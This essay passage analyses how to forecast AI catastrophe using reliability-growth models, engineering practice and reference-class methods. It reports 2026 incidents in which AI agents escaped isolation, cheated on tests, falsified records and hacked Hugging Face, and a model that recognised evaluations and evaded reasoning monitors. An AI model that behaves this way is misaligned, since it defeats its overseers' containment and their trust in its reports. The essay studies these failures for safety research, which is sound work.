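The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which advises the American government on space launches, bases its predictions on the record of more than 800 missions and on reliability growth, the standard way engineers describe how failure rates fall with use. The more flights a family of rockets has made, the more reliable its next launch is likely to be. Among small rockets, 4 of 11 failed on their first flight.

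In the early 1960s J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed a pattern in the failures of several kinds of machine, including jet engines. When he plotted total failures against total hours of operation on logarithmic scales, the points fell close to a straight line. Larry Crow, a statistician at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, or AMSAA, later turned this into what engineers call the Crow-AMSAA model. In the model, the number of failures to expect by time T is

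N(T) = λT^β

where T measures total use, such as hours or flights. The number λ (lambda) is how many failures to expect in the first unit of use. The number β (beta) describes the learning. If β is 1, the failure rate never changes. If β is below 1, failures become rarer as people find and remove faults, and if it is above 1, they become more common.

The failure rate at any moment is the slope of that curve, λβT^(β−1). If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the expected number of failures is the square root of T, and the failure rate is 0.5 divided by the square root of T. The rate falls from 0.5 at T = 1 to 0.05 at T = 100, so the machine becomes ten times more reliable after a hundredfold increase in use. The expected number of failures by T = 100 is 10.

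Suppose that a share *q* of failures is irretrievable. The expected number of irretrievable failures is then *q*N, and the chance of having none is exp(−*q*N). If every failure is irretrievable, the chance of getting through the 10 expected failures is about 0.005%. The chance rises to 37% if one in ten is irretrievable, and to 90% if one in a hundred is. Making the machine ten times more reliable again would take 100 expected failures in total, and the chance of surviving them all would drop to 37% even if only one in a hundred were irretrievable.

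In this model, β equals the current failure rate divided by the average rate so far, so real records give some idea of its value. Boeing's figures for jets since 1959 give an average of 0.65 fatal accidents per million departures. The rate for 2025 is about 0.09, or 0.12 if Air India's crash is included, so β is roughly 0.15. For the longer list of reactor accidents, the average is about 0.67% per reactor-year and the latest rate is 0.4%, so β is about 0.6. Jacklin's data on small satellites give a β of about 1.2. These estimates are rough because the records do not follow the curve closely, but the differences between them are large.

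With λ kept at 1, they affect the cost of learning as follows.

| β | Expected failures by the time the rate is a tenth of its value at T = 1 | Chance of no irretrievable failure if *q* = 0.1 | Chance if *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (roughly jets) | 1.5 | 86% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 37% | 90% |
| 0.6 (roughly reactors) | 32 | 4% | 73% |

Jets look like the best precedent in the table only because it gives every technology the same λ. There were 645 fatal jet accidents, and if each had carried a 1% chance of being irretrievable, the chance of getting through them all would have been about 0.2%. Power reactors improved slowly, but they have had only four core melts on Rose and Sweeting's count. Even if each had carried a 10% chance of being irretrievable, the chance of getting through all four would have been 67%. Core melts are a much rarer kind of event than fatal crashes, and there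 are far fewer reactors than flights. Still, if failures might be final, it is better to start with few of them than to learn quickly from many. Reactor designers tried to keep failures few by adding backup cooling and thick containment buildings before anything had gone wrong.

The calculation depends on several assumptions, most of which fit AI poorly. One is that failures are independent, but a single flaw in a widely used model could cause thousands of failures on the same day. Another is that people notice each failure and find its cause. The calculation also assumes that engineers are improving one machine under steady conditions and that their changes remove more faults than they add, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months and then give the new ones harder work. The curve is a pattern observed in many machines, and no law of physics requires the next one to follow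 it.

Finally, the calculation uses a single value of *q* throughout. If *q* rose as systems became more capable, the later failures would be the dangerous ones, even if they were rare. The records of other machines cannot show whether *q* is large for AI, because no failure in them ended all further attempts. For jets, 645 fatal crashes with no such outcome put *q* below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. Even without these statistics, we can tell that *q* is low for jets, because a crash leaves other jets flying and investigators free to examine the wreck.

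Failures in these records have often been final for the people who built the machine. Seradata's list has 17 rockets that failed on their first flight, excluding Spectrum, which had failed only the day before. Four of the 17 never flew again, so *q* was about a quarter for a single design. It was zero for spaceflight as a whole, because other companies could keep launching their own rockets.

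## Whether AI failures will come early enough to learn from

Airlines could learn from a crash because the next jet they flew was much like the one that crashed. AI developers want each system to be more capable than the last, so a failure in a weak system helps them only if the lesson still holds for a stronger one. They also need to learn that lesson before the first critical try, which nobody can fully rehearse because a full rehearsal would be just as dangerous. People disagree about how much developers can learn from partial rehearsals.

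### The case for learning from weaker systems

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which lists reasons to expect disaster. Several researchers objected to how it treated trial and error, and commenters on *Irretrievability* later collected their objections. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human ratings, thought Yudkowsky often switched between the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try and the much stronger claim that "you can't learn anything about alignment from experimentation and failures before the critical try". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offered the clarification that "you do still get to learn from non-existential failures". Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, thought that talk of a first critical try understated the importance of trial and error on non-critical tries.

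Marks set out his own view under the 2026 essay. He accepts that there will be critical tries, because at each level of capability there is some chance of a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. But he thinks people can use weaker AIs to lower that chance substantially beforehand, by studying how they go wrong, having them do safety research, and strengthening the world's defences. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. The process repeats at each level of capability until a catastrophe happens or people hand over to AIs that can manage the rest properly.

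Marks gave no figures, but a made-up example shows why the amount of learning matters so much. If the risk in round *i* is *r*ᵢ, the chance of getting through *n* rounds is (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)…(1 − *r*ₙ). Suppose there are four rounds and the first carries a 20% risk.

| How well lessons carry over | Risk in each round | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| They just keep pace with rising capability | 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 59% |
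| They halve the risk each time | 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 33% |
| They fall behind rising capability | 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% | 83% |

Three forecasters could agree that there will be four critical tries and still disagree this widely. Marks complains that Yudkowsky, in his writing, does a poor job of modelling what people can do with weaker systems and rarely engages with the best reasons to expect such work to help.

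It is also unclear which event would count as the critical try. A commenter whom Marks calls Ryan pointed out that most hopeful plans involve handing safety research over to AIs. The critical try could then be the whole handover, the first moment AIs could take over if they all conspired, or the superintelligence that those AIs eventually build. Ryan thought most of the difficulty lay in handing over to AIs that would actually do a good job. Yudkowsky is closer to this view than his tone suggests. He told another reader that a data centre full of AI geniuses would count as a victory if it could stabilise the world and was smart enough to notice that it could not align its successor, though he doubts that developers will get such a system.

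Kokotajlo described two ways to make a first critical try less dangerous. Developers can make it less of a first by running huge, realistic tests and preventing the AI from recognising them as tests. They can make it less critical by adding monitoring and backup protections, and even by paying AIs to cooperate, so that a misaligned system does less damage. He places much of his remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, which might help developers detect a bad system in time. Someone replied that a company that detected one would carry on anyway to stop a rival from catching up. This objection concerns how companies would act on what they learn, so it holds even if they learn a great deal from weaker systems.

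### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky denies saying that developers can learn nothing. NASA learned from its earlier probes, and he grants that Mars Observer might have failed sooner without them, but he says NASA "had not learned enough". One commenter illustrated the difference between learning something and learning enough with a painter who asks whether this month's sales will cover the rent, a question that isn't answered by saying that selling pictures brings in money.

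He gives a reason to expect too little learning from AI failures. People can survive an experiment only if the AI in it is unable to kill them, and an AI that reasons correctly will know this. He compares developers to philosophers in a Greek city who want to choose a trustworthy dictator by watching a boy's behavior. The boy knows they are watching and that bigger people can punish him, and he will have a different mind by the time he rules.

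Ryan replied that this leaves a disagreement about degree. Christiano, Marks and Yudkowsky all accept that some lessons will carry over and some won't, and *Irretrievability* does not establish how many will. Marks agreed, and said that was why the essay had not changed his mind. Yudkowsky had said more about this in the 2022 list. A reader who went back to the list found it extremely negative about what safe experiments could teach, and judged Marks's summary of it accurate and Christiano's only mildly exaggerated.

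Yudkowsky is right that learning something is different from learning enough, and Ryan is right that Yudkowsky has not shown how much is enough. We can't determine that from Mars Observer either, because NASA had not learned enough by 1993, but nearly all the Mars missions launched after 2000 succeeded.

Another commenter traced the dispute to how many differences between weak and strong systems would be fatal. In this commenter's view, Yudkowsky thinks a single important difference is probably enough, while the optimists think most differences are harmless. Nobody has measured how likely each difference is to cause disaster in AI, but the overall risk depends heavily on it. Suppose a critical system differs from everything tested before it in ten ways that might matter. If each difference independently has a 2% chance of causing disaster, the chance of escaping all ten is 82%. If each has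 a 30% chance, it is about 3%.

One reader proposed that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who predicts a sudden change in kind, because Tetlock's research on forecasting suggests that nothing is truly unique and that people can usually learn something from similar cases. This is a sensible starting point, but thresholds do exist. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives the example of a bomb that might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb with a tenth of the yield, and then one with a fifth, would not make the full-sized bomb safe.

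Scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a bomb could set off the nitrogen in the air, but they understood the physics well enough to calculate whether it would. Arthur Compton had decided to leave the project if the chance came out above three in a million. With such a theory, small explosions are useful because each one could reveal an error in the calculations. A commenter on *Irretrievability* made a similar argument about asteroids: people could practise deflecting small ones and expect the skill to carry over to a large one, since both are lumps of rock that mostly follow their orbits. In both cases, people have a theory that lets them apply what they learn from safe tests to the dangerous event.

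### What high-reliability engineers rely on

The physicist worked from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. The physicist claims no expertise in their methods but saw them used up close. The engineers first establish exactly what a device has to do and what heat, vibration and radiation it will be exposed to. They then build models that predict the performance of the whole device from the tolerances of its parts. In laboratory tests, they care less whether the device passes than whether the measurements match the models, because a mismatch means the models left something out.

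Even then, nobody really counts on the device until it has gone through a realistic full-scale test. The solar probe's engineers couldn't run one because they had no way to put their instrument inside the sun's corona beforehand, but it worked the first time, as the Webb telescope did.

AI developers have trouble with the first step. A sensor has to report a certain quantity every few milliseconds, with no more than a certain error. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for an AI that founds and runs a company, because it would be valuable for doing things nobody had thought of. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI disagrees. In 2021 he called the rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of smart people had ever made, and he later urged researchers to write hundreds of pages on what an AI should do in various settings. AI companies now write long documents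 of this kind for their chatbots. The physicist replies that a clever AI following the letter of such rules would find loopholes, and that "Don't do bad things" would be enough for one following their spirit.

That reply goes too far, because a detailed document can help testers agree on what counts as disobedience even though it cannot make an AI obey. A commenter on the essay also pointed to the methods of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which engineers list the outcomes they must avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, and then prevent those conditions. These methods do not require a full description of what a system should do.

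*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check that a system met its safety requirements. The fatal errors came earlier, when engineers wrote requirements that missed a hazard. On the 737 MAX, for example, they did not deal with the danger of a single faulty sensor. AI developers also have to foresee dangers, but in uses they may not know about. Nor can they properly check that a system meets its requirements, because nobody understands in detail how a trained network works. They have to test it from the outside, which the paper says gives "very low confidence".

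Outside testing is not enough to show that a system meets the highest reliability standards. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, an engineer would need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. A company running a million copies of an AI could collect that many hours in about four months, which no aircraft maker could do. This advantage should help with common faults. But the statistics apply only to the conditions in which the copies ran, so three billion hours of answering customers' questions would be little evidence of how reliably an AI would run a research laboratory.

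The physicist also distinguishes reliability from robustness. A car might work 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track and still crash at high speed in cold rain. Today's language models can be very reliable at familiar tasks, but people still find unusual prompts that make them break their rules.

Engineers who do not fully trust one part add others to catch its failures. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, simple devices that watch a complicated system from outside and intervene when it leaves safe limits. A guard at a nuclear plant needs only a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, rather than a full model of the core. This works where checking a system is much easier than doing its job. Cutting an AI off from the internet is a guard of this kind, because engineers can state the limit in a sentence, but an AI that has to work in the outside world cannot stay cut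 off. A guard that checks whether an AI's research advice is honest is much harder to build.

Several layers of protection help only if they fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten methods fail together once in ten billion cases. If the methods always fail together, the risk stays at 10%. Even if only half of each method's failures come from one shared cause, the risk is still about 5%, however many methods developers add.

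Dung and Mai compared seven methods of aligning AI against seven conditions that might make them fail. The three cheapest methods train a model on human ratings, on another AI's ratings, or on answers from a weaker model, and they share almost all their weaknesses. For example, all three could fail if a model learned early in its training to pretend to be aligned. The best affordable combination was to have AIs debate each other before a human judge and to adjust a model's internal representations of ideas such as honesty. No one has shown that debate works in a leading model. The comparison is theoretical and leaves out isolation and monitoring, which probably fail for somewhat different reasons from training. But an AI that is good at hacking and understands how its developers watch it might defeat both isolation and monitoring.

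*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written by a former ExxonMobil engineer and published by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre on the road at once but discovers a flat spare only in an emergency. Operators can learn from evident failures, provided they are not catastrophic. The engineer warns that if developers catch a model deceiving them in a test and then train it to pass that test, they may remove the deception or teach the model to hide it better. If the model learns to hide it, the developers have turned an evident failure into a hidden one and will learn less from later accidents.

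AI developers therefore test on an enormous scale and have several layers of protection, which may not be independent of one another. But they have no theory that predicts how a new model will behave if it is more powerful than any they have tested, and engineers rely on such a theory when they get only one try.

### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Agents that should have been isolated escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

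Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not approved, mostly to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. They also tried to falsify records of what they had done, but only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

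OpenAI's response was substantial. In August it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. By November it had introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

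This fits LeCun's account of refinement well, since the system failed, the public found out, and the company made expensive changes. It also fits Marks's account, since OpenAI used smaller models to decide whether to train a larger one. There is some evidence that such repairs work. In another case, OpenAI reran situations in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. But rerunning old failures is the easiest test of a repair, because the engineers already know what to look for.

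Speed also matters, and one commenter on *Irretrievability* described the whole problem as a race between how fast a system goes off course and how fast its controllers can correct it. In July the agents needed only a few hours to find a general way of cheating, and after one agent found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours. Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. If the monitors work, that should be fast enough to stop a repeat of July, but it would be too slow for a system that could do lasting harm in ten minutes.

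Other facts support Yudkowsky. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, but this early warning did not prevent the attack. In September, after the first round of repairs, an agent in training got out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI had kept a few connections open for purposes such as logging. When it set AI agents to attack those connections, they found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI paused its most advanced training again, then resumed it without internet access.

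De Havilland's redesign of the Comet removed the cause of the crashes, whereas most of the repairs OpenAI has described make it harder for agents to get out and do less about what led them to try. OpenAI has also raised its standards for aligned behaviour, but says it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Part of the cause of these attempts may be easy to remove, since 30% to 40% of the targets in the July test were reportedly impossible to break into in the intended way, and researchers know that impossible tasks encourage cheating. The models were also running without their usual safeguards, so their behaviour is weak evidence about the products people use.

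The investigation was limited. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* noted that OpenAI let the investigators answer only certain questions, and that almost all their data covered a single week. The investigators could not run the model mainly responsible. They had so much to read that they relied on OpenAI's own models, including one that had played a minor part in the attack. One of these models did not mention that an agent's action was plainly deceptive. One commenter contrasted this with the access that America's National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. The comparison is apt because aviation became safe partly through investigators who did not need the airline's permission.

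The July attack does not strongly support either camp, because both expected survivable failures before the critical try. The September escape is a little more informative. Suppose a second escape within three months was 50% likely if LeCun's view is right and 75% likely if Yudkowsky's is. A reader who had thought the two views equally likely should then move to 60% for Yudkowsky's. That is a modest change for such an alarming event, and a strong case for his view would require several more failures after repair.

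The most worrying possibility is that people learn the wrong lesson. Months before these events became public, a commenter on *Irretrievability* described a future in which early AIs escape but developers shut them down before anyone dies. In that scenario, the companies treat the escapes as a cybersecurity problem, spend money on it and seem to solve it, and the public concludes that rogue AI is manageable. It is too early to say whether this is happening, and the safety cases suggest that OpenAI sees more than a security problem. But stronger containment alone would produce the same reassuring record whether or not the problem goes beyond security.

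### When a model recognises a test

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, makes such records harder to interpret. OpenAI found that it showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026). In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Suppose a model never misbehaves in tasks it classifies as tests, but misbehaves in 10% of all others. If it detects half its tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 5%. If it detects 99% of them, they will measure 0.1%. That fiftyfold drop would look like excellent reliability growth on a chart, but the failure rate in real use would still be 10%.

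When a model recognises tests, testers can no longer take its good results at face value the way they can with a rocket or a car. The model may still behave the same way outside tests, just as people often drive the same way after a driving test as they did during it.

### Observations that would move a fair reader

Since the dispute is about how much carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones, the most useful observations compare successive models.

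| What to watch | Result that favours the success-prone class | Result that favours the failure-prone class |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts of how often a new model will misbehave, made from weaker models before anyone tests it | Accurate for several generations | Often much too low |
| Faults that developers have repaired | They stay repaired in stronger models | They return in new forms |
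| Who notices a serious failure first | The developer's own monitors, within minutes | Outsiders, or the developer days later |
| Misbehaviour in tests and in real use | About the same rate | Much more in real use |
| What the repairs change | What models try to do | Only what models are able to reach |

The forecasts should count most, because they are the closest thing AI has to an engineer's comparison of measurements with a model. A developer that could predict next year's failures from this year's systems would have begun to supply the missing theory. Yudkowsky's claim that safe experiments teach too little would become much harder to defend if the predictions held even when a new model gained an ability its predecessors lacked entirely, such as breaking out of its test environment. The number of faults developers had repaired would not matter much if new failures kept surprising them.

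By this standard, the events of 2026 look more like the failure-prone class, both in who noticed the faults first and in whether the faults stayed fixed. Both observations are from one company, OpenAI, in one year, and it has since changed its monitoring in ways that could reverse them.

People also need to agree beforehand on what each result would mean, because a threshold they argue about only after an accident does little to help them learn from it. OpenAI had already defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability, but after the July attack outsiders and the company disagreed about whether its models had reached it. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said that if this did not reach the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold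 worked. Two weeks later OpenAI decided that its upcoming Astra model might be at the critical level, and applied its strictest controls.

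## Methods for choosing a reference class on principle

People can also agree on how to choose a precedent before they know which forecast it will produce. Philosophers, statisticians and planners have proposed rules for this, and most work reasonably well on the problems they were designed for. Nearly all of them require past cases that share the new case's most important features, and superintelligence has no such cases.

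### The narrowest reliable class

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, proposed the best-known rule for dealing with it, which is that a forecaster should use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". An insurer pricing a policy for a 50-year-old woman who smokes would start with all customers, narrow them to women, then to women of about 50, then to smokers among them, and stop before the group became too small to give a reliable death rate.

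The mathematician James Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, adds that the forecaster should narrow the class only by features that correlate with the outcome. His example is Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian drug smuggler whose sentence depended on how much heroin he had carried on seven earlier trips. The court estimated this from the amounts found on other Nigerian couriers caught at the same New York airport in the same period. Shonubi's day job was collecting bridge tolls, but nobody had any reason to think this affected how much heroin he carried. Franklin also leaves out redundant features, which correlate with the outcome but add no information beyond that provided by other features.

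No past case shares all the relevant features of superintelligence, so a forecaster has to drop some features to find any cases. Reichenbach's rule doesn't specify which ones to drop. A forecaster following it could keep the lack of a second chance and choose space probes, or keep improvement over many versions and choose airliners.

Changing the definition of probability does not help much, as Hájek argued. The classical interpretation, for example, counts equally possible cases, but the count depends on how we divide the possibilities. The chance of an unsafe outcome from AI is one half if we divide the outcomes into safe and unsafe, but two thirds if we divide them into safe, harmful and fatal.

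Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. In the invented agency's files, the chance of failure given that a project is the first of its kind and the chance given that veterans run it are different quantities, so they don't contradict each other. He concedes that this does not settle which one to act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that the real difficulty is working out which objective considerations should constrain a person's degrees of belief.

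### Letting the data choose

The choice of reference class matters in lawsuits. Suppose a woman gets cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyer will compare her with women under 50 who have no family history of cancer, and the company's lawyer will compare her with smokers. If the jury uses everything known about her, the reference class will contain only her.

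The law professor Edward Cheng (2009) pointed out in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* that statisticians face the same choice when they fit a curve to scattered points. A straight line may miss the pattern, while a very wiggly curve follows random noise and predicts new points badly. A reference class that is too broad has the first problem, and one that is too narrow has the second. Statisticians choose between curves with formulas that reward a close fit and penalise complexity, and Cheng proposed that courts use them to choose between reference classes.

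The best-known formula is the Akaike Information Criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of quantities the statistician has to estimate, and *L* is the probability of the observed data under the fitted model. A lower score is better. The scores for the agency's 100 files follow.

| How the agency divides its files | Failure rates to estimate | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| No division | 1 | 89.9 |
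| Firsts and repeats | 2 | 62.7 |
| Firsts, repeats by veterans, repeats by other teams | 3 | 63.6 |

Separating first-of-their-kind projects from repeats greatly improves the score, but separating veteran teams makes it slightly worse, because one failure in 40 projects is too close to three in 40 to justify another rate. So the agency has little reason to think that veterans do better, and if a veteran team takes on a first-of-its-kind project, 60% is a better estimate of the project's chance of failure than 2.5%.

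Using the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to choose a reference class is real progress, but the method does not extend to superintelligence. AIC compares ways of dividing one set of records with one kind of outcome, so it can't compare lost missions with fatal accidents per flight, which are different outcomes in different records. It also can't measure the effect of a feature that no past case had. If none of 100 past projects could work against the people building it, their records contain no information about how much that ability would matter.

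Cheng claimed to have solved the reference class problem only for courts. He wrote that nobody knows how to find the single best class, but that a court only has to decide which side's class is better. In the AI debate, both sides' classes could be poor.

Franklin considers what to do when the ideal class is empty and the broader ones conflict. Suppose 99% of Texans are millionaires, only 1% of philosophers are, and Jones is a Texan philosopher. Franklin calls this problem "unsolved" and thinks any way of combining such different figures would be unreliable. In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, the philosopher Paul Thorn argues against the common view that nobody can draw a conclusion from two overlapping classes without data on the overlap.

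*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) contains an example that happens to support Thorn. A thousand people attended a rodeo, but only ten paid. Ten attendees were former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only person in both groups. The paper presents this as a case in which the evidence supports several different answers about whether he paid. But nine scouts and two Canadians make 11 payments, and only ten people paid, so one payer must belong to both groups. Alfred must therefore have paid. Precedents for AI don't come with totals that fit together like this, so the same deduction won't work for them.

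Roth and Tolbert's main result concerns predictions made in bulk. Suppose two models predict which of several thousand patients will return to hospital, and they disagree about many of them. The returns among those patients will show that at least one model is wrong, and its developers can then correct it. If the developers keep making such corrections, the models can't go on disagreeing about a large share of the patients, though they can still disagree about a single patient.

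The first critical try is a single case, but AI developers also make many smaller predictions that they could check against outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 50 repaired faults a 10% chance of returning in the next model, and another gives each a 40% chance. If 18 return, the first forecaster should revise that estimate. But people would still have to judge how much evidence those faults provide about a superintelligence.

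### Rules from forecasting practice

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky worked out a procedure in the 1970s for correcting an expert's forecast.

1. Choose a reference class.
2. Find out how outcomes are distributed within it.
3. Ask the expert for an intuitive forecast of the new case.
4. Estimate how well such forecasts predict outcomes, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).
5. Move the forecast towards the class average to allow for its unreliability.

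If the reliability in step 4 is *r*, the corrected forecast is the class average plus *r* times the gap between the expert's forecast and that average. Kahneman and Tversky gave the example of an editor who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. If the editor's reliability is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 8,800.

Nobody has a record of forecasting superintelligence, so *r* should be low, perhaps 0.1. The table applies the procedure to two experts, starting from the failure rates for new rockets given earlier.

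| Reference class | Class average | Corrected forecast if the expert expects 90% | Corrected forecast if the expert expects 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced American builders' new rockets | 10% | 18% | 9.5% |
| All new rockets since 2010, first flights | 45% | 49.5% | 41% |

Replacing the pessimist with the optimist lowers the forecast by only 8.5 percentage points, but changing the reference class moves it by more than 30. The procedure therefore limits an overconfident expert's influence on the forecast but makes the choice of reference class more important.

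The Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues developed a similar method for public works, called reference class forecasting. According to APM's *How can project managers reduce risk in an uncertain world*, planners collect finished projects, work out the distribution of their results, and use it to find the most likely result for the new one. For costs, they usually add a percentage to the builder's estimate, and they add more if they want to be more certain of staying within budget. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005.

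In 2004, consultants applied reference class forecasting to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The basic estimate was £255 million. Based on past rail projects, they added 57%, bringing it to £400 million, for an 80% chance of staying within budget. Edinburgh eventually built one shortened line from its original plans. The line opened in 2014 and cost £776 million. It differed somewhat from the proposed line, and prices had risen, but even the corrected estimate looks too low. The method's general record is better. In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared it with the usual alternatives on real projects and found it the most accurate for both cost and time.

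The choice of reference class matters even for railways. *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define “Similar”* (2026) describes a study that grouped American transit projects by features such as track length, number of stations and the share of the route underground, instead of by labels like "light rail". The percentages planners would have to add to their estimates changed with the grouping. The article advises planners to write down what they mean by "similar" and to test other definitions, which AI forecasters could easily do too.

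Flyvbjerg's method could help with ordinary questions about AI projects. In 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve superintelligence alignment, and within a year it had disbanded the team responsible. A record of how often research groups meet such deadlines would have given good reason to doubt that plan. But to estimate the risk of human extinction, the method would need many finished projects that could have failed in that way, and no finished project has done so.

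Planners with few close matches can weight cases by similarity. Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, recommend this when managers know neither what causes success nor what outcomes are possible. The managers collect many analogous cases, rate how similar each is to their own, and average the results, giving closer matches more weight. For example, McDonald's might study tobacco, gambling and firearms companies to learn how to respond to worries about obesity.

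Some evidence suggests that using many cases works. In a study of private-equity investments, *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) found that a whole reference class gave better results than a few analogies the investor already knew. McKinsey's *Taking the “outside view”* describes one group of investors who expected a return of about 50% on a current investment. When they filled in a table of similar investments, they saw that the closest matches had earned less than half that.

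Lovallo and colleagues also tested the weighting on films. Ordinary filmgoers read short descriptions of 19 new films and rated how similar each was to earlier ones. According to Courtney and colleagues, averaging the earlier films' revenues, weighted by those ratings, gave forecasts about twice as accurate as expert opinion and standard regression. In McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, Lovallo reports a larger improvement, with an average error of 25% compared with the 100% a studio head admitted to. Lovallo offered to charge the studio only if the method helped, but the studio head declined because he did not want evidence that he should have chosen other films.

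Filmgoers know a lot about what makes people buy tickets, and their similarity ratings soon proved useful when checked against box office results, but nobody can check a rating of how similar a superintelligence is to a space probe. Ratings can also shift to suit a conclusion, as they did among Holyoak and Simon's mock judges.

Lovallo's safeguard is for everyone, including the most senior decision maker, to agree on the cases before seeing the results. This is difficult with famous machines because people already know the results, as with Chernobyl. The two camps could instead agree on a description, such as every uncrewed craft sent beyond Earth orbit in the 1990s, and only then look up which craft fit it and how they fared.

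### Whether the shared features cause the outcome

McKinsey holds that even groundbreaking inventions have a reference class. Its example is EMI, the Beatles' record company, which entered the medical market in the 1970s with the CT scanner. The scanner won its inventor a Nobel Prize, but EMI lost money and left the market because competitors already had similar X-ray technology and bigger sales networks. Newcomers to an industry often lose to established firms in this way, so EMI's failure had precedents even though its machine was new.

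EMI's case suggests asking whether the features two cases share produced the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) traces a strict version of this test to the philosopher Mary Hesse, who held that a scientific analogy needs observable similarities, a causal link between those similarities and the further feature to be inferred, and no known difference in anything essential to that link. Paul Bartha's later, looser account requires a clear connection in the known case between the shared features and the outcome, and some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case.

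Both accounts are better than counting similarities. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and rotate, and several have moons. More similarities would not have helped his argument much unless they had something to do with life. A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps they could live on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, but cold makes life harder, so the warmer Mars was more likely to support life.

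Hesse's causal condition may be too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that lightning would also be attracted to metal points. He was right, though he knew of no causal link between the 12 properties and the attraction. A strong correlation can therefore be enough. Nobody has a comparable list of properties shared by superintelligence and earlier machines, so an argument from those machines depends more on causal links.

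The causal test checks whether the cause of each side's favourite precedent could also arise with AI. Mars Observer probably failed because vapours leaked slowly through valves for 11 months, which no test on the ground had reproduced. The comparison would be a good one if an AI's goals or beliefs drifted over months of work in ways that short tests missed. Viking 1 was lost because its means of repair depended on the same software that engineers were repairing. An AI company would share this problem if it relied on a model to help maintain the program that monitors that model, and could avoid it by keeping the monitor separate.

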